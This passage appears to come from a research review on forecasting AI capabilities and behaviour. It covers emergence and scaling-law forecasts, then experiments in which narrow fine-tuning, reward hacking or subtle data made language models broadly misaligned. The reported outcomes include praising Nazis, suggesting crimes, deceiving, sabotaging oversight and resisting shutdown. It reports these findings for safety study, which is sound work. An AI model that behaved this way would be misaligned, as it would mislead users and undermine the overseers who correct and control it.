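The middle column shows steady improvement throughout, but someone who looked only at the last column would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with scale instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, they found that the small models did slightly better than chance. A test with 100 questions cannot reliably detect a success rate of one in a thousand. They then examined published claims of emergence on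 BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of them involved two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Later work found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored partly trained models on two sets of exam questions in three ways, two of them continuous. On all three measures, performance improved only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Even on a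 continuous measure, the results fell into two clusters, as though some models had learned the method and others had not.

If large models behave like this, scaling laws could at best give the odds that a training run produces a skill. Suppose 30 per cent of runs at a given size produce it. The average over many runs may rise smoothly with size, but a company trains one frontier model at a time and cannot tell from the average whether that model will have the skill. Nobody knows whether frontier models behave this way, because nobody repeats such expensive runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, and that researchers still cannot tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

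### Why smoothness in hindsight is not a forecast

Even where the scoring critique is right, it shows only that someone could have drawn a smooth curve afterwards. To forecast success on the 20-step task, a researcher needs to know in advance how many steps it has, how fast per-step accuracy will rise, and whether mistakes are independent. Small errors in these inputs produce large errors in the forecast. If she predicts 95 per cent accuracy per step and the true figure is 98, she will expect the model to succeed about a third of the time when it actually succeeds about two-thirds of the time.

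She also has to pick the right smooth measure before the jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, because researchers may look for a smooth measure only after seeing a skill appear. It adds that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a program that is 95 per cent correct may not run, and a break-in fails if the attacker completes only 19 of its 20 steps.

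The critique has a practical use for monitoring. A model with 60 per cent accuracy per step would complete the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so testers who run a thousand attempts will probably see only failures. If they score each step, they can see how close the model is to succeeding. This works for tasks that divide into known steps, such as finding a weakness and then obtaining a password. Step scores are less useful if a model might succeed by a route that the testers didn't foresee.

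### Predicting a large model from small ones

The best-known real forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, and without using any results from the run, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It did this by fitting the law above to models trained in the same way with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

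It also tried to predict a skill, writing short Python functions. Here it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and a second law:

*−(average logarithm of the success rate) = α × C^(−k)*

The logarithm makes a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 visible. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

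This is strong evidence that developers can forecast some skills, but only those that small models already have to some degree. The law can't be fitted to a success rate of zero, so OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

Trends can also reverse. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a gamble was wise given its odds, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 did very well, though extending the trend would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

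Scores on multiple-choice tests have proved surprisingly hard to forecast, although the tests look simpler than programming. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason using five families of models and twelve tests. They first measured the probability a model assigns to the correct answer among everything it could write. On a set of hard school science questions, the logarithm of this probability tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they compared the correct answer with only the other listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link further.

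Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change with scale on each question, because these changes don't cancel out when averaged over the test. Continuous scoring did not restore the link between scores and computing power, so it is a more limited remedy than Schaeffer's 2023 paper seemed to suggest.

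### Predicting a skill that models do not yet show

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, attempted the harder problem of forecasting when models will acquire a skill, using only models that score at or near chance. They relied on fine-tuning, extra training on examples of the task, which makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the weaker the model that could show it. They measured how this threshold moved as they reduced the number of examples, then extended the curve to the handful that a user might put in a prompt:

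*loss at which the skill appears = k × (log D)^α + C*

*D* is the number of examples, and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants.

The researchers fitted the curve to partly trained versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was close to the true one on all four tests. They then left out the later 3-billion versions to test how far ahead the method could predict. In training compute, it could predict the threshold 4.3 times ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times ahead on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times ahead on common-sense questions.

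The next table calculates how much calendar time these factors represent. The growth rates are its least reliable inputs. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the computing power of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. They also note that companies no longer disclose the computing power used to train most frontier models. Because the current rate is uncertain, the table also includes an assumed fivefold yearly rate for comparison. The last column adds a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less computing power.

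| Test | Lead in training compute | At 2.5-fold a year | At fivefold a year | At fivefold, with threefold efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 19 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Grammar | 2.3 times | 11 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Common sense | 1.9 times | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Most of these periods are long enough for a three-month safety review, but none is long enough for a law that takes two years to pass and enforce. The warning time may be longer in practice, since the threshold marks only the point where a model starts to beat chance, and the model may have to improve much more before it is dangerous. But the experiment was easier than a real forecast because Snell and colleagues knew which skill to look for, had examples to train on, and tested models of the same family.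 When they compared two families that differed only in their training text, the skill appeared earlier in one. Their method correctly predicted which one, but it needed a small model from each family to do so.

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they could not check. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of a set of hard programming problems. The researchers estimated that a model of the same kind would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

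The same conversion would turn OpenAI's thousandfold lead into between four and seven and a half years of growth, but the company had far less notice than that. It made the forecasts after GPT-4's run had begun, so it had at most the rest of the run to act on them. Its small models could stand in for GPT-4 because they used the same training methods, which small models from years earlier would not have done.

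### Forecasting agents from public data

Outsiders cannot train small versions of a company's next model, so they have looked for other data on which to base predictions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared the scores of many existing models on many tests. They found that a single underlying factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation, so a model's results on some tests help to predict its results on others. This can reduce the number of tests an evaluator has to run. But Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method needs scores from a new family of models before it can make predictions about that family, so it gives little warning, before training, of what a new family will be able to do.

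Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of forecasting the best score at a future date. For each of several past dates, they used only the data available at the time to predict the results of later models. The best method predicted the common factor from the release date and then the test score from the common factor, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. A similar method that used public ratings of chatbots in place of the common factor was off by 9 or 10 points, and predicting directly from computing power was off by 12. Some of the forecasts looked only two months ahead, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate the methods would be over longer periods.

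They then used the chatbot ratings to forecast how agents would perform in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, they predicted 54 per cent for a model with a few simple tools and 87 per cent for one whose users had worked hard to get the best from it. This 33-point gap is several times the error in their back-tests. Much of it comes from what people build around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems with their simple tools, while the best public system built on it solved 62 per cent.

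The best public score in August 2025 was about 75 per cent, which was between the two forecasts for five months later. Known faults in the test's marking would make even a final result hard to grade. Their forecast for AI research engineering was much less certain. They expected agents to match an expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a government to plan much around.

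### Has prediction improved for post-training?

The GPT-4 forecast concerned pre-training, but many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which had no established scaling law until recently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for one. They found that the success rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve:

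*R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)*

*R₀* is the success rate before this training, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *C_mid* is the amount of computing at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run, on mathematics problems, closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

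These predictions were made in advance, but they extrapolate to only two or three times as much computing power, compared with a thousand times or more for GPT-4. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, a jump well beyond the range they tested. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, although results on a separate mathematics competition followed a similar trend.

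Reinforcement learning results also depend more on the methods used. Some approaches that led at small scale fell behind at larger scale, and others were too unstable to forecast. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, so a forecast based on last year's methods may be too low even if its curve fits those methods well.

By October 2026 the range of reliable prediction had not grown much. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that rises by a fixed amount each time computing power doubles. Both fit the data almost perfectly, and both predict mathematics results well up to twice the computing power in the data. Their predictions for coding and planning are less steady. The paper adds that performance usually levels off late in training, beyond the reach of most research budgets.

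This makes longer forecasts difficult. In an invented example with *R₀* = 20 per cent, *A* = 80 per cent, *B* = 1 and *C_mid* = 10,000 hours, the success rate is 40 per cent at 5,000 hours, 50 per cent at 10,000 and 60 per cent at 20,000. A rule of "10 points per doubling" fits all three exactly.

| Processor-hours | S-shaped curve | 10 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (last result) | 60% | 60% |
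| 40,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 200,000 | 77% | 93% |

The two forecasts differ by 2 points at twice the computing power and by 16 points at ten times. The first three results don't show which forecast is right.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's loss after pre-training strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship becomes more regular as that amount grows. A developer could therefore forecast the loss from small runs and use it to estimate performance after reinforcement learning. The paper's estimate of the final performance ceiling is weak evidence about frontier models, because only models with 20 million parameters had enough data to fit it.

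Prediction has improved because reinforcement learning now has usable scaling laws, which it previously lacked. But the published evidence suggests that a developer who relies more heavily on reinforcement learning can't predict as far ahead as OpenAI could in 2023. Companies may have better methods that they haven't published.

### Skills that nobody thought to test

All these methods require researchers to name a task first. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can give a general model any input, so a skill may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any subject and use most of GPT-3's abilities. The researchers also had language models predict whether people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend. They oppose this use, but tested it as an example of a harmful ability that could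 develop without anyone looking for it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes releasing a model and seeing how people use it as one of the best ways to identify new capabilities. This is a problem when a capability is dangerous, because the developer would learn of it only after people already have access to it, unless the developer first gives the model to a small group and watches closely. New tools and methods that draw more out of a model can also reveal unexpected capabilities, but the developer chooses when to add them and can repeat its tests each time before anyone else gets them.

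## Training experiments: predicting how a model will behave

Forecasting what a model will be able to do starts with a named skill. Forecasting how it will tend to behave, its propensity, is harder, because the human text it was trained on describes nearly every way people behave, and further training on one subject can change its behavior on another. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately caused such changes, worked out part of the mechanism, and begun to score predictions of them.

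### What a model takes from the human record

Knowing who wrote a text makes it easier to predict. A reader who can tell from the first lines of a post that its author is a bitter former employee can guess much of the rest, and inferring the author helps a model predict text in pre-training in the same way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It hypothesizes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate the personas in its text, and that post-training then builds the assistant from fragments of many of them. If so, the assistant may inherit values from those personas that its developers never intended.

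Anthropic's version of this idea is the persona selection model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns in pre-training to simulate people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example pushes the model toward whichever character best explains that example. Developers shape the character indirectly, through the examples they write, and several characters may fit the same examples.

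A simple calculation shows how a narrow lesson could change a whole character. If each example is evidence about who is speaking, then

*odds after n examples = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^n*

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the example is from one character than from another. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 that the speaker doesn't care about harming people, and that such a speaker is three times as likely as a decent one to hand over flawed code without a warning. After nine examples of flawed code the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the careless speaker, who also gives bad medical advice. If the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, both speakers would supply it, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not move. Real training does not literally perform this calculation, but the experiments below fit it surprisingly well.

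Experiments cannot test the strongest form of the claim, that a model can produce any character in the human record, but a weaker form has decent support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for four character traits in the open model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and the same directions could still largely steer the model after post-training. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The assistant took on some of the characters' traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the assistant was like.

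### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the request presented the flaws as teaching material. A survey of experts before publication showed that the result was highly unexpected.

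OpenAI reproduced the result and tested how far it extends. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

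Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a developer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach three-quarters. It also appeared when the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and never saw an example of bad conduct written by someone else. This makes it less likely that the effect is merely copying.

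Training can make a model misaligned even when the data contains nothing wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, so a developer who checked each one separately would have approved them all. But the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to between 29 and 51 per cent.

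In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave more generally as though it were in the nineteenth century, as *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) notes. The data is harmless, and the result makes sense once someone points out that nineteenth-century writers used those names. *Behavioral Couplings* itself describes an effect that would be harder to catch. Training on documents can link two behaviours without visibly changing either, so a test at that point would find nothing, but later fine-tuning on one behaviour then brings out the other.

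*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. The data looked ordinary and unrelated to honesty, but it made the model more dishonest. Monitoring revealed this only after customers had the model, though Anthropic was still able to use the finding to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8.

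### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these cases a careful reader could at least find a connection between the data and the later behaviour, but not in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a "teacher" model that is instructed to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained on those numbers alone sometimes comes to prefer cats. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model.

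Some traits that have passed between models in this way, such as a fondness for cats, are harmless, but Ye and colleagues also list misalignment among them. Companies increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so a flaw in one model could spread to another through data that passes every inspection.

The effect may be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power and restricts how far the model's numbers can change. If that is right, a developer could avoid the problem by training differently. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can easily check the explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

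### Misalignment from cheating in training

Unlike insecure code and number sequences, which are artificial, reward hacking arises on its own in reinforcement learning, when a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in this way became broadly misaligned under realistic training conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes two further findings from what appears to be the same study. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers broke the model's association between reward hacking and bad character.

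The first finding is bad news for monitoring, because chat is much easier to test than long tasks with tools. The second supports the persona account, because the cheating had the broad effect only while the model treated it as a sign of a bad character.

OpenAI had studied much the same kind of cheating a few months earlier and had seen it spread to different behaviours. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The two companies used different models, training and tests, and any of these could explain why the results differed. But a forecaster who had read OpenAI's paper in the summer would probably have expected Anthropic's experiment to find less misalignment than it did.

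### Changing what a model reads about AI

If models learn their characters from text, then text about AI should affect how they behave. A model trained on stories of machines that deceive their makers might learn that this is how machines behave, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

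The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with about 9 per cent of the documents filtered out to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios were based on articles and others on textbooks, and the researchers had written synthetic documents only about those based on articles.

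| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored the content of the answers would choose the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time. The extra text about bad AI took the model from slightly better than chance to chance, and had no effect on scenarios that the text did not cover. The extra text about good AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI and still did better than chance, perhaps because most human text favours honest and cooperative answers.

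All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model pretrained with extra text about good AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap between these two models was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, so roughly 70 per cent of it remained.

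Other results were harder to foresee. The model trained with extra text about bad AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. Someone who ranked the two models before post-training would have put them in the wrong order. Adding the text about good AI only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as adding it throughout (15 per cent misaligned choices after post-training, against 13). An assessor who studied only the first 99 per cent of such a run would miss most of what shaped the result.

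This is the best direct evidence for the human-record premise, but the models were far behind the frontier and each was trained only once. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. The tests asked models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in a real task. The extra text about good AI also didn't protect against emergent misalignment, so a model can start with better tendencies and still lose them after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

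The influence of pre-training also seems to depend on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small artificial worlds, where the researchers controlled everything a model read. Changing the mix of pre-training data had little effect on how far misbehaviour spread from easy tasks. For a hard task, the change nearly doubled the ratio of spread to misbehaviour on the task itself, from about 0.20 to 0.37.

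### Whether personas make the surprises intelligible

The persona account also supports a more hopeful view of monitoring. A model that draws on human characters should mostly fail in ways people have seen before, and the same few characters should recur, whereas an optimiser with no human background might pursue its goal by means nobody would recognise. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Anthropic even recommends, as part of its persona selection model, that people reason about assistants in human terms and expect to learn something from it.

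Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many components (2.1 million in this case), each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the model's activity before and after training on bad answers, took the 1,000 components whose activity had increased most, and strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote. Ten strongly affected how misaligned the model was. The most powerful, which they named "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm.

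Strengthening the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The persona's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The written reasoning of some of the reasoning models included a name for the character being played, such as a "bad boy".

The most valuable result for early warning comes from models trained on small amounts of bad data. When only 5 per cent of the training answers were malicious or wrong, the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona was already more active. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat at coding. A developer who watched this component would have had a sign of trouble before the behaviour appeared. It took only 35 further training steps, with four correct answers in each, to remove almost all the misalignment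 caused by insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as correct code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening single components produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these components, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Misaligned models can also partly report the change themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own behaviour shift when they become misaligned and shift back after retraining.

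But OpenAI's researchers already knew their model was misaligned, and they had a test that revealed the misbehaviour and a copy of the model from just before a short round of training. A company checking whether months of post-training have introduced an unknown fault has none of these advantages. Encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones ranked among the 100 components that increased most even when the test questions weren't used, but someone would still have to work out which of the 100 mattered.

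*Conditional misalignment* tested several published remedies for misalignment, such as mixing good data with the bad or retraining on good data afterwards. The models then passed standard tests, but the misalignment could return when a prompt contained cues from the original training.

Some researchers doubt that the phenomenon is as coherent as the persona account implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Models seemed to recover almost at once when retrained on good answers, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal signature that consistently predicts when misalignment will begin.

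*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained models on harmless but unusual preferences. Of their coherent answers to general questions, 5.9 per cent were graded as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had reported 4.0 per cent for deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data has as much effect as malicious data, a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that the model has adopted a malicious persona. Some of that rate may be error by the model that grades the answers. This objection is weaker against the large effects that OpenAI and Vetter and colleagues produced by changing a single component.

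A single overall rate of misalignment also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. OpenAI's models also differed in this way, with those trained on insecure code more often mentioning a desire for control and those trained on bad advice more often giving users harmful advice. A developer deciding whether to let a model run its servers would want to know which of these behaviours to expect.

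The persona account explains why training on flawed code does no harm when the code is meant for a class, why training on correct answers undoes the damage so quickly, and why the same components recur. It also narrows the list of things to test for. But it does little to explain why a model trained on a row of numbers can pick up a fondness for cats, and it doesn't let researchers predict which of several plausible characters a new data set will bring out. Reinforcement learning may make the account even less useful, since a model rewarded for results could learn behavior that no human character ever had.

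### How well people and models predict side effects

Predicting a result before it is known is the stricter test of understanding. Ye and colleagues note that only dozens of surprising training results were known, each either constructed in the course of a full research paper or discovered by accident. That is too few to test a theory, so they automated the search. Their system wrote or selected small sets of about 150 training examples, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, and kept the sets that looked ordinary but changed the model's behaviour. It found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and recommending drunk driving.

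They then showed 64 of these sets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to guess which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four people failed an attention check, which left 21 researchers and 168 guesses. Most sets caused more than one of the behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86 per cent of the time.

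About 67 per cent of the sets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored slightly higher than the experts did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often, which accounts for most of the cases where it was right without naming the behaviour the set was designed to cause. When only the designed behaviour counted as correct, the experts scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. But the search had favoured data whose effects are hard to predict, so experts would presumably do better on ordinary data.

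Ye and colleagues also ran a test that was close to predicting unknown behaviours. They gave a frontier model each data set without a list of behaviours and asked it to name four possible side effects. For 81 per cent of the sets, at least one of the four bore some resemblance to the designed behaviour. This is better than one might expect from the record of surprises. But every set had a side effect, so the test did not measure how many false alarms the model would raise on data that has none. Developers would soon stop reading the warnings if most of them were false.

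A second group, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), did measure false alarms. In *Alignment Forecasting*, they built more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given data set would clearly increase a given kind of failure, such as deception or flattery. The questions cover 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure. To make the test realistic, they held out the five strongest models and some of the training sets, so forecasters had to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

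When simply asked for a prediction, frontier models did about as well as chance. In a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour ranked the cases slightly worse than chance. The best system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. It had an AI read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushed toward misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the failure was in general and how prone the model already was to it.

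About 22 per cent of the combinations led to a failure. If the system is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, out of 100 combinations it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures, miss 7, and raise a false alarm on about 24 of the other 78. This would help a developer decide which data to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for approving data without further tests. The system's probabilities were only moderately informative, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for predicting 22 per cent every time.

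Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured failures with multiple-choice questions and used sets of only 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to clean real training data, the models in most cases did better on the multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they also behaved better in open conversation.

Researchers can also look at how a model responds to the data instead of reading the data themselves. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples, then added that average to its activity while it answered test questions, without training it. They tested this on data with hidden preferences that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected. The table shows the share of answers that named the preferred thing for one model, Qwen3-14B.

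| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | Actual, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the four predictions were close. The method predicted that the model would name Reagan more often, but not that it would do so almost every time, and for New York it predicted a change in the wrong direction. The reported results are also the best from a range of settings, which may make even the close predictions look more accurate than the method usually is. Still, the method detected something in data where every ordinary inspection had found nothing, and it used about a fifth of the computation that training takes.

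The most regular result so far concerns how far a fault spreads once it exists. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed a line:

*Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)*

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. In an invented example with α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 20 per cent of medical questions would also give them to about 10 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 50 per cent, the home-repair rate would be about 21 per cent, and if it were 90 per cent, about 49 per cent.

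For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different companies and with different training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for flattery and 67 per cent for unsafe answers. There were exceptions, such as one model whose unsafe behaviour spread from sports to medicine with a slope of 0.16, when the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. They also found that training only the last few layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe answers.

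Mukherjee's line is the closest thing to a scaling law in the study of propensities, but it gives a later warning than OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which needed only smaller models. To use it, a developer must train the model and measure its behaviour on one subject, and must already have measured other models on the second subject to know where the line lies. The line saves testing and could reveal that a fault is likely to have spread to areas nobody has checked, but it cannot predict a behaviour for which nobody has drawn a line.

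Researchers can now predict known kinds of side effect better than chance, with about 70 per cent accuracy in the most demanding trial. They can sometimes name an effect without being given a list of possibilities. None of these papers reports that anyone forecast the results on insecure code, bird names or number sequences before the experiments. No one has published a scored forecast of how a frontier model's behaviour would change over full post-training either. That process uses far more data than these experiments did and has several stages that interact.

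Until such forecasts exist, a developer may do better to train a small model on the data first and see what happens. Of the sets that Ye and colleagues found with their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 72 per cent had the same effect on all five of the other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Such a trial takes little compute and could be run before the main training begins. It is less reliable for the sets whose effects the AI forecasters all failed to predict, where it would be most useful. Only 53 per cent of those had the same effect on every model.

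## Tests before release compared with what models then did

Developers cannot yet forecast reliably how a training run will change a model's behaviour, so they mostly finish the model and then test it. The tests can mislead developers when they are too small or too unlike real use, or when the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have recently measured each of these problems, and the incidents of 2026 make it possible to compare what testers knew with what models then did.

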